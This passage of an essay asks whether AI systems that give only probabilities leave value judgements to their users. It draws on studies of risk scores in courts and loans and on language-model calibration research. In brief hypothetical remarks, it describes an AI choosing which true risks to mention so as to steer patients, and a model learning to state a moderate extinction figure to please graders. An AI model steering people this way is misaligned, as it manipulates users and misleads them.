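Green and Chen (2020) designed an experiment to tell these two effects apart, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Of the 2,140 Americans they recruited online, 1,040 considered criminal defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 considered applicants for government home-improvement loans. A tutorial explained that risk was only one consideration. Defendants have an interest in their liberty, and the loans exist to help low-income people who cannot get affordable loans from banks.

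Half the participants in each task saw a risk score from a model that Green and Chen had trained on real cases. The score was the chance, as a percentage in steps of 10, that a defendant would miss the trial or be arrested again, or that an applicant would default. The model gave no advice about what to do, so it worked roughly like a probability-only AI.

Asking people to estimate the risk before deciding would have drawn everyone's attention to risk. Green and Chen therefore had roughly three quarters of the participants only make decisions and the rest only estimate the risk, and paid the estimators a bonus based on their Brier scores. The researchers used the estimators' average for each case as a proxy for the risk the deciders perceived.

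| | Bail, no score | Bail, score shown | Loans, no score | Loans, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Share detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Same, at a perceived risk of 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| Same, at a perceived risk of 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the loan task, people had greatly overestimated the applicants' risk, and the score corrected this. If their priorities had stayed the same, they should have approved more loans. In Green and Chen's simulations, the rejection rate was 14.9% in that case, compared with 23.2% given how people actually behaved.

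Jeffrey's threshold gives a rough idea of the size of the change. The fitted curve reaches an even chance of rejection at a perceived risk of about 70% without the score and about 53% with it. By the ratio (1 − P)/P, people who had not seen the score acted as though a default were a little over 0.4 times as bad as turning away a good applicant. For those who had seen it, the figure was about 0.9, even though nobody had told them anything new about what a default costs.

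In the bail experiment, by contrast, the risk at which participants were equally likely to detain or release someone hardly changed (from about 46% to 45%), but the curve became steeper, so participants detained fewer people at low risk and more at high risk. They seem to have given more weight to risk and less to other considerations. In the simulations, this change in weighting lowered detention rates for both Black and white defendants but widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

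The participants did not seem to notice any of this. Afterwards, they divided 100 points among the considerations that a judge or loan officer should weigh. Those who had seen the score gave risk about the same share as the others, and even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

People who saw the score reported no more confidence in their decisions. This counts against the possibility that some of them relied more on risk because the score made them surer of their estimates. Greater certainty also would not explain why rejections rose even at very low perceived risks.

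A bigger difficulty is the use of the estimators' judgments as a stand-in for the risk the deciders perceived. Only the estimators earned more for being accurate, so the deciders may have paid less attention to the score. If they had ignored it, their rejection rate would have stayed at about 22%, which is close to what happened. Green and Chen reply that weaker attention could not explain why almost half the applicants whose estimated risk fell became more likely to be rejected. But if the deciders were ignoring the score, chance alone would produce roughly that share.

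A better reply is their finding that the deciders tended to treat an applicant more favorably the more the score lowered the applicant's estimated risk, so they were using the score. Perhaps they used it to rank applicants while turning down about as many as they would have without it. That would be a smaller change than a doubled dislike of defaults, but it would still be awkward for Jeffrey, in whose account the physician compares the level of the probability with a threshold.

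### Randomised trials with professionals

Green and Chen describe one experiment that used judges rather than people recruited online. The 340 judges sentenced imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. However, their decisions had no consequences for anyone.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in which judges made real bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each of 1,891 first hearings, a judge either released the arrested person on a signature or required cash bail. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The assessment also recommended one of the two options, using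 a formula that took account of how much misbehaviour the county would tolerate, so the judge received a threshold set by someone else along with the risk scores.

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. But the share of people who had to post cash bail was almost the same, at 25.2% without the assessment and 25.6% with it. The judge also did not become better at telling who would misbehave. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis, also found little overall effect, with hints of a difference between men and women.

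This result may not be as reassuring as it looks, since the loan experiment would also have looked reassuring if Green and Chen had measured only rejections. The Dane County trial did not record how risky the judge thought each person was, so changes in the judge's risk estimates and priorities could have cancelled out unnoticed. A judge who sees scores in some cases may also start guessing them in the others, which would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to study how this general kind of behaviour could bias the trial's results.

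College admissions provide a larger test. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models that were about equally good at predicting whether a selective American university would admit an applicant. The models gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Showing them the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect may well be zero.

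The result suggests that experts can partly offset the arbitrariness of choosing one of several equally accurate models. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the data are still compatible with an increase of one percentage point, a quarter of that rate. The officers also had each applicant's essays and recommendation letters, and the score was a forecast of their own office's decisions. A loan officer who has little information about an applicant and could not estimate the default risk herself might rely more on the score.

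### Courts before and after risk scores

Observational studies cover more judges over longer periods, but other changes in the courts can distort their results. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, along with a recommendation to keep those with low scores out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just above and just below the cutoff, who were otherwise much alike. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

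But judges followed the recommendation less than half the time, and their departures favored young defendants. Young people get high scores because they reoffend more often, yet judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 points. This is the best evidence that professionals can do what Jeffrey asked of them, taking the prediction into account while keeping their own view of what a 19-year-old deserves.

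The results were less satisfying for the people who had introduced the scores, because overall incarceration for nonviolent offences did not change and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

A change in Kentucky's bail policy makes it possible to separate the effect of advice from the effect of a prediction. Judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk ones before and after the change. Bail without a money condition became about 50% more common for the low- and moderate-risk group. Part of this increase came from judges who had not looked at the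 risk levels before and now had to. After accounting for that, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase among borderline cases to the recommendation alone.

The recommendation added nothing to what the judges knew about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that if someone they released later committed a crime, part of the blame would fall on whoever designed the recommendation. This is an argument for Jeffrey's proposal, because a judge given only a probability can shift less of the blame and has to take responsibility for the decision.

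Even so, the judges kept a good deal of discretion. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of Kentucky defendants released rose by only 4 percentage points, when it would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendations. According to Albright, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Leaving the decision to users allows their prejudices to influence it, as well as their considered values.

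Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this literature in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on courts. They also describe a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues which suggests that many judges never had a threshold of the kind Jeffrey imagined. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, and stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of predicted risk, not just the next riskiest. Some of this may reflect considerations other than risk, but the study's evidence suggests that judges also made mistakes, such as giving too much weight to the current charge.

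### Reading words and percentages

Steele used the IPCC's coarse verbal scale for probabilities to argue that advisers make value judgements. Readers also interpret the scale's terms differently from the IPCC. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the terms on people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

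FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of readers in the study interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers with the words raised this to 40%, so most people still misread them. One of the researchers also said that people's opinions affected their interpretations. Jeffrey wanted readers to apply their values when deciding what to do with a probability, but here their views affected which probability they thought they had been given.

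Misreading a forecast can change a decision just as an error in the forecast can. Suppose the IPCC calls a flood "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%, and a town council takes this to mean about 25%. If the council insures against any risk above 15%, it will buy insurance that it would not have bought if it had understood the phrase as intended.

Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to put a numerical range beside each term and to let authors narrow the range when their evidence allows. "Likely (65%–75%)" is more informative than "likely". Even with these ranges, people would still disagree about what the numbers represent. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two incompatible kinds of statistics, and concludes that they express only how well the evidence fits a hypothesis according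 to some method. If so, the council cannot safely compare "likely" with its threshold, because the threshold applies to the probability of the flood.

Bare percentages also confuse people. In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days with conditions like tomorrow's. Most people in New York chose that answer, but it was the least popular one in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan. People in those cities most often chose "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area".

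A European who reads "0.05" for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 might therefore expect rain for 5% of the day, or a little over an hour. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest saying what the percentage is a percentage of. That is easy for rain but much harder for human extinction. Even for rain, Höltgen notes, somebody has to decide how much water counts and where to measure it.

### Confidence in language models

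Language models usually explain their answers, and people judge an answer's reliability partly from the explanation. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared the probability that models assigned to their own answers with users' estimates of the probability that those answers were correct. Users who read the models' standard explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, users' estimates moved closer to that confidence, and users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

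Sunnie Kim and colleagues found something similar with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still relied too much on its wrong answers. A vaguer phrase, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

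A system that output only a number would avoid the problem of long, persuasive explanations, but it would also give users less help in noticing a bad number. In a trial by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people made forecasts and could consult a language model. One version gave careful forecasting advice, while the researchers set up another to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. Each version made people between 24% and 28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker model gave no numerical forecasts. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether they could recognise good advice.

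These trials used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models forecast much better, so deferring to them will be sensible more often, and users will have fewer chances to learn when it isn't. The trials measured accuracy, trust and reliance, but not whether a model's number changes what people care about, as the score apparently did in the loan task.

### Which true answer people see

The loan participants saw a number for the chance of default and none for the good a loan would do. Such omissions can matter in medicine too. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues published an experiment in which patients, doctors and students imagined having lung cancer and chose between two treatments:

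| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Die during treatment | 10% | 0% |
| Dead within one year | 32% | 23% |
| Dead within five years | 66% | 78% |

Patients would have good reason to choose radiation if they saw only the first row, and surgery if they saw only the last. McNeil and colleagues showed people all three rows and changed only whether the figures gave the share of patients who would survive or the share who would die. With the survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% with the death figures. The wording affected doctors as much as patients.

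People's choices can also depend on whether a reduction in risk is described in relative or absolute terms. A drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack from 2% to 1% halves the risk, but also lowers it by one percentage point. In 1993 David Malenka and colleagues asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective drugs for an imaginary disease. About 57% preferred the drug whose benefit the questionnaire described in relative terms, and about 15% preferred the one it described in absolute terms.

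A system that chooses which risks to mention could therefore steer people without stating any false probabilities. To steer more patients toward surgery, it could give the five-year figures first and state them as chances of survival, and checking its calibration would not reveal this.

A machine that answers only the question it is asked cannot steer people in this way. Instead, the questioner chooses what to ask and how to word it, and may choose badly. A frightened patient might ask, "What is the chance that the operation kills me?", receive an accurate 10%, and never ask about the next five years. Her doctor would know to ask about both treatments and all three periods. If the system gives the probability of a statement, the patient also has to choose between entering "I will survive" and "I will die".

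So this arrangement suits people who know what to ask. For others, a developer might add a feature that suggests further questions. This would help the patient a great deal, but it would again let the software influence what she notices. The person who chooses the question is also often not the one who decides. An agency that buys a default score chooses the question for all its loan officers, and an officer with 30 files to get through may never ask another.

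### Whether the users or the displays are at fault

A defender of Jeffrey can reply that there is nothing wrong with the probabilities themselves. A loan officer's nervousness does not change an applicant's chance of default, and if people misread a number, someone should design a better display. This is right as a defence of the independence claim, because the experiments give no reason to think that anyone's ethical values affected the figures.

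The reply is a weaker defence of the division-of-labour claim. If a developer knows that showing only the chance of default makes officers reject more applicants at the same perceived risk, choosing that display has much the same effect as lowering the officers' threshold. The officers still sign the decisions, without knowing that anything has changed.

In earlier experiments, Green and Chen found that people made slightly more accurate and fairer predictions when they gave their own estimate before seeing the score. Explanations and feedback did not help. Green and Chen leave open whether any method would stop the score from changing people's priorities.

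It is also unclear which priorities were the participants' own. People who did not see the score may have given defaults too little weight because nothing reminded them to consider defaults. The loan experiment shows that the display affects how much weight people give to risk, but not which display best lets them act on their values.

This effect doesn't justify going back to verdicts either, since Kentucky's recommendations influenced judges without telling them anything new about the defendants. A loan agency worried about the effect could show a second probability beside the chance of default, such as the chance that the applicant will still have a leaking roof in a year if the agency refuses the loan. Someone would have to decide to show this second probability, and the agency would need to test whether loan officers then gave it too much weight.

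## Measurements of language models that state probabilities

A loan officer can sensibly compare a probability with her threshold only if the probability is roughly right. Green and Chen built their model only to score loans, but a general AI that reports only probabilities would have to do well on almost any question. Language models are the closest working systems to such an AI.

### Forecasts compared with experts' forecasts

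Several AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled in with public records such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 AI submissions ahead of the superforecasters in early results on dataset questions. On market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first AI to do so.

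Across both kinds of question, the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41. A gap of that size would be unremarkable if the two were equally accurate, but the result does not show that they are. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the AI systems have kept improving since the Forecasting Research Institute last collected human forecasts. The institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Progress has still been faster than the institute expected. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the best language models 0.017 Brier points behind and projected that they would catch up around November 2026.

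Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each market question, so a system that simply copied the price would score as well as the market. He found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026 had done worse than the price, and that none had reliably beaten it once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Copying a good price is a sensible way to be accurate, and it helps users who have no other access to the price. But a user who already knows the price and asks an AI for a second opinion may only get the same price back.

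The contests that Metaculus runs use new human forecasts each time and hide them from the bots. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The bots' average of −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 means they typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. The average of −0.26 that Wilson reports for summer 2026 corresponds to 99.7%. But four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

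Neither contest is a good test of very small probabilities. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which gives very low thresholds little weight. The Metaculus score is logarithmic and gives them more, but the two teams had only 99 questions in common in the spring. Jeffrey's physician, whose threshold is 0.001, cannot use either result to decide whether to rely on a language model. Alexander adds that nobody yet knows how well forecasting skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The intensive-care unit needed conditional forecasts, with one risk for each treatment.

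### Confidence in their own answers

Users also want to know how likely a model's own answer is to be right, and here the results are more mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of which are more than a year old. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

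In one of the tests, the researchers could calculate the correct probability from American life tables. Given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, the models guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a chance of 34.2% on average, but the real chance was 9.6%. Over the whole test, models trained to reason at length stated 53.5%, close to their real chance of 54.2%, while ordinary chat models stated 66.5% and had a real chance of 52.8%.

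ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 later models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were calculations, and others were close to unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% earns an average Brier penalty of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest penalties, at 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 0.105. Five of the models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, got 0.367. Since the penalty also falls when a model gets more answers right, some of these differences reflect knowledge as well as calibration.

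The error was much larger on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses calculus to study shapes. They asked it to pick conjectures it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open. The model's average probability was 61.7%, but it settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%. Its Brier penalty was 0.351, while answering "50%" every time would have resulted in 0.25.

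The model chose the problems itself, and anyone who picks what looks most promising tends to pick what they have overrated. A well-calibrated forecaster would allow for that. The probabilities still ranked the problems usefully. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for a few problems could have used the list to decide where to start. But if she had been willing to spend a week on any problem the model gave at least an even chance, she would have taken on all 87. Jeffrey's users need the probabilities themselves to be accurate, which a good ranking does not ensure.

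Readers can use a record like this one to correct the model's stated probabilities. Someone who sees "80%" from this model on a similar problem could read it as nearer 40%, since the model settled three of the eight problems to which it gave probabilities in that range. The correction involves only epistemic values, but it rests on very few cases and may not apply to the next model.

In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and also rated their overall confidence in the forecast. The probabilities roughly matched how often each result occurred. The confidence ratings did not work as probabilities, but forecasts with higher ratings tended to be better. The models' favoured result occurred in 73.1% of cases in the most confident group and 49.8% in the least confident. If a screen shows "home win 55%, confidence 80%", the 55% is the number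 to compare with a threshold.

### Why 241 models agree on 10%

Nobody can correct a probability of human extinction this way, because there is no record to correct it with. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for this probability, and their median answer was 10%. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offers, without web access. Each time, it gave a probability with a 90% confidence range, the cause it rated most likely out of four, and a short explanation.

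The models' estimates had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the AI researchers. The standard deviation fell from 5.5 points among models released before March 2026 to 3.4 among later ones. In 88% of answers, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

More expensive language models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. In Kauk's statistical model, the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a language model costing $0.03 per million input tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one) to 13.2% for one costing $16. More reasoning hardly changed the estimate but raised the upper end of the range, which was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one.

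Kauk thinks the 10% plausibly reflects an average of what humans have written, as shaped by alignment training, the stage in which developers adjust how a model behaves. The narrow spread fits this reading, as does the fact that 18% of the explanations mention surveys, experts or forecasters. The models cannot simply be copying the researchers' survey, whose median was 5% and whose mean was 16.2%, but people have published many other estimates. The small effect of reasoning also fits. In the spring contest, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much they reasoned, and the one that reasoned more scored better in every pair. If the models were working out the risk of extinction from evidence, one might therefore expect extra reasoning to change their answers more than it did, although there may be too little evidence to reason from.

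The agreement of 241 models looks like a great deal of evidence, but it is much less if the models share their errors. Suppose that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of n equally reliable models is then about as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are equivalent to about 2 independent estimates. Nobody has measured the correlation for this question, and measuring it directly requires knowing the right answer. But models that learned from much the same text could easily have a correlation that high. A minister who hears that 241 systems put the risk near 10% should not treat this as 241 independent opinions, and the researchers' disagreement may better show how uncertain the matter is.

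Alignment training could also make the number depend on values. If the people who grade a model's answers prefer those that sound neither alarmist nor complacent, the model may learn to give a moderate figure whatever the evidence. The 10% would then partly reflect a view about what a responsible system should tell the public, so the independence claim would be false for that figure. Kauk's data cannot show whether this happened. He suggests training models on data that excludes published estimates to see whether the figure persists, and checking whether stated risks follow measured capabilities. Some of the higher figures from expensive models may rest on more than an average of human opinion.

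### Choices at the same level of risk

Many developers also sell language models as systems that act. A model that sends too many patients to intensive care may be overestimating their risk, or it may be estimating the risk correctly but acting cautiously. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone through hidden winds, decided how urgently simulated patients needed care, and divided money between safer and riskier investments.

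In each task, the participants rated the risk from 0 to 100 and made a choice, which the researchers placed in one of five categories from most cautious to most aggressive. For each participant, the researchers fitted a curve showing the expected choice at every level of rated risk, and they used the curve's average height as the measure of risk attitude. By this measure, a model is cautious if it acts carefully even when it has rated the risk as low.

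GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. Grok 4, the sixth model, was the most aggressive with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money. The models covered only a narrow part of the range found among people, which Sun and colleagues suspect results from alignment training.

The method compares what models do at the same stated risk, so this result is about their choices. A model could have a strong attitude to risk and still report accurate probabilities. The ratings also reflect more than probability, since "how dangerous is this?" covers both how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it would be. This makes the models' attitudes to risk harder to interpret. If two models treat every patient identically but one rates each patient's risk 20 points higher, that model will look more aggressive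 because it takes the same action at a higher stated risk. In the drone task, the models gave their ratings only after the flight, so the ratings may partly describe how the flight went.

If the models' attitudes to risk are real, they are a good argument for Jeffrey's position. A hospital that replaced one of these models with another could change how many patients it treats as urgent without changing any written policy. If the hospital took only a probability from the model and set its own threshold, the model's attitude to risk would have less influence on which patients are treated as urgent. That attitude could still affect the probability itself, which this experiment was not designed to test.

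### "I don't know" as a threshold

A system that only answers questions still chooses whether to answer. Abstention, or declining to answer, therefore involves a threshold even if nobody has written one down.

Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests should state this threshold openly. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With confidence p, the expected score for answering is:

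p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points when t is 0.75 and 9 points when t is 0.9. It measures how bad a wrong answer is relative to how good a right one is, like the ratio that gave Jeffrey's physician her threshold. For the statement "this lot is clean", the physician's ratio of 999 gives a t of 0.999, and the veterinarian's ratio of 19 gives 0.95. A test with no penalty for errors has a t of zero, so always guessing gives the best expected score.

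Whoever sets t makes a value judgement. The user makes it if she states t in her instructions. A developer who trains the model with one fixed penalty makes it for every user, so the model declines to answer the same questions for the physician and the veterinarian.

A model's threshold is hard to infer from its answers. One measure of how readily a model guesses is how often it gives a wrong answer instead of "I don't know" on the questions it does not answer correctly. The firm Artificial Analysis uses this measure in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and calls it the hallucination rate.

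One model may have a much higher guess rate than another because its developers set a lower threshold, or because it is worse at recognising what it does not know. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on 30, and a 10% chance on the other 30. The table compares its expected results if it is well calibrated with its expected results if it is overconfident and treats its 60% chances as 95% chances.

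| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Guess rate | Score if t is 0.5 | Score if t is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated, answers above 50% | 56 | 14 | 30 | 32% | 42 | −70 |
| Well calibrated, answers above 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 3% | 36 | 20 |
| Overconfident, answers above 90% | 56 | 14 | 30 | 32% | 42 | −70 |

The first and third models give identical answers. The first has a threshold that suits people who don't mind errors much, while the third has a strict threshold but overestimates how likely it is to be right. A tester could tell them apart by asking for a probability with every answer. On questions that both models get right 60% of the time, the first would state 60% and the third would state 95%.

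A model with a low guess rate can also withhold right answers. In the table, the stricter of the two well-calibrated models withholds 18 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. That is worthwhile for a pharmacist checking a dose, but not for someone trying to recall the name of a film. The guess rate also differs from the share of all answers that are wrong, so a model with a higher guess rate can give fewer wrong answers. A model that gets 60% of questions right and has a guess rate of 60% gives 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, while a model that gets 40% right and has a guess rate of 50% gives 30.

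A model that always gave a probability would avoid this threshold, and some already come close. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused a question and stated low confidence instead. OpenAI's models and the older Gemini 2.5 models refused more often, mainly when a question asked for a particular word from a well-known book. Most of those refusals were about copyright. The researchers scored every refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, so they counted decisions about what a model may properly reproduce as uncertainty about the answer.

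### Wording, presentation and stakes

Several experiments show that a model's stated probability often changes when someone asks for it in a different way, which would not happen if it depended only on the evidence.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six openly available models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as a user's. The models gave up to 26% higher confidence to an answer when it was presented as their own. An answer that would get 70% as the user's might get 88% as the model's, enough to cross an 80% threshold with no new evidence. Presenting the model's answers as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

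The way a model is asked for a probability also affects its answer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares estimates of a model's success based on how much effort a task would take it, how able it is, or how confident it is. On standard tasks, a Llama model's estimates were 12 points too low when based on effort, 15 points too high when based on ability and 25 points too high when based on confidence. A GPT model's estimates were within 2 points of its real success rate when based on effort or ability, and 11 points too high when based on confidence. *LEAP* (2026) compares two ways of getting a forecast from the same five models. When asked for the whole forecast at once, the models tended to put too much probability on one outcome. Estimating how strongly the pieces of evidence bear on each outcome, and then combining the results, produced more cautious forecasts whose confidence was closer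 to their accuracy.

Even with the same prompt, a model can state different probabilities from one run to the next. In Kauk's study, only about half of the variation among single answers came from consistent differences between models and settings. The rest came from differences between runs, so he averaged five runs. He used only one English wording, so it is unknown how much the 10% would change with another.

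These findings do not show that ethical values affect the probabilities. A model's bias toward its own answers is a fault by purely epistemic standards, like a researcher's excessive faith in her own results. But the bias allows whoever writes the instructions to change the stated probability, perhaps without noticing. A company that wants its assistant to seem reliable could choose the question that produces the highest confidence, without anyone deliberately stating a false probability.

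These comparisons change the form of the question but not what depends on the answer. A direct test of the independence claim would change only the stakes. Someone could give a model the laboratory's results for a vaccine lot and ask for the probability of contamination, saying in one version that the vaccine is for children and in another that it is for monkeys. The mention of children might itself be evidence, for example because factories may take more care with children's vaccines. Both versions would therefore have to describe the same production line and checks. If the probability were still higher for the children's vaccine, the model would be doing part of the physician's job. The test would also be cheap, since Kauk's 3,330 queries cost about $35 in total.

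## Where one detailed design, Scientist AI, places its values

Language models learn partly from people's approval, so it is hard to tell what a probability they state is based on. Scientist AI, an untested design proposed by LawZero, would give probabilities that depend only on a prior and on evidence. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for such a system and prove theorems about any system that meets them, but they support several premises only with informal arguments. The design is still detailed enough to show what people have to decide even when they try to keep values out of a predictor.

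In Scientist AI, software around the predictor prepares its training data, proposes hypotheses for it to consider, and decides whether to release its answers.

### Sorting facts from claims

The first step is to label the training data. A record counts as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. All other text becomes a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. It is true that the society stated this, but the claim itself is a separate hypothesis. The predictor gives it a probability based on how well it helps explain all the data.

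The labels should make the predictor less likely to repeat popular opinion. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained to continue text would learn to write that sentence, but a predictor trained on labelled claims would learn about the people who write it. Likewise, a hundred articles that put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% would be evidence of what their authors wrote, and perhaps that they had all read the same survey.

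But labelling a statement as a fact means accepting it, in Rudner's sense. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although researchers inferred it from many studies rather than measuring it directly. Bengio and colleagues define facts more strictly, yet one of their examples of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is also the conclusion of a theory. Neither example is controversial, but someone has to decide how to label harder cases, such as "Dioxin causes cancer in people".

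In the rat liver example, "This slide shows a malignant tumour" looks like a measurement but records a judgement. If engineers enter the 1990 panel's majority verdicts as facts, the predictor has no basis for treating any of them as uncertain. If they enter seven claims for each slide, one from each pathologist, the predictor can learn which slides were borderline. The design favours the second method because it treats records as claims by default, which is a good way to postpone acceptance.

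In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that engineers could label whole databases instead of individual statements. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a collection of verified facts would alarm anyone trained in the humanities. Bengio replied that computer programs and formally checked proofs are easy sources of facts, and that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. The facts are mainly meant to teach the predictor what a factual statement looks like, so that people can later ask it about politics or psychology in the same form.

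This is a fair answer for scattered errors, but the errors in a database can all be biased in the same direction. If the staff of a pathology archive tended to call doubtful slides benign, labelling the archive as fact would build thousands of those decisions into the evidence.

### Whether "torture is wrong" gets a probability

Moral claims enter the data as records of who said what. Everyone can agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong", even people who think moral statements are neither true nor false, so Bengio and colleagues think the labelling needs no controversial philosophy. They add that if moral statements do have truth values, the system is not guaranteed to find them.

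The next step requires the system to consider whether a source's claim is true when explaining why the source made it. Bengio and colleagues exempt "Red is the best colour" because they treat it as an expression of preference. Someone has to decide the philosophical question of whether "torture is wrong" is more like that sentence or more like "the Earth is flat". If it is treated as a preference, the system has no probability to give. If it is treated as a factual claim, the system will return a number such as 0.97, which some users will take as a verdict on ethics. The designers could avoid taking a side by refusing all such questions, but they would still be deciding what people may use the system for.

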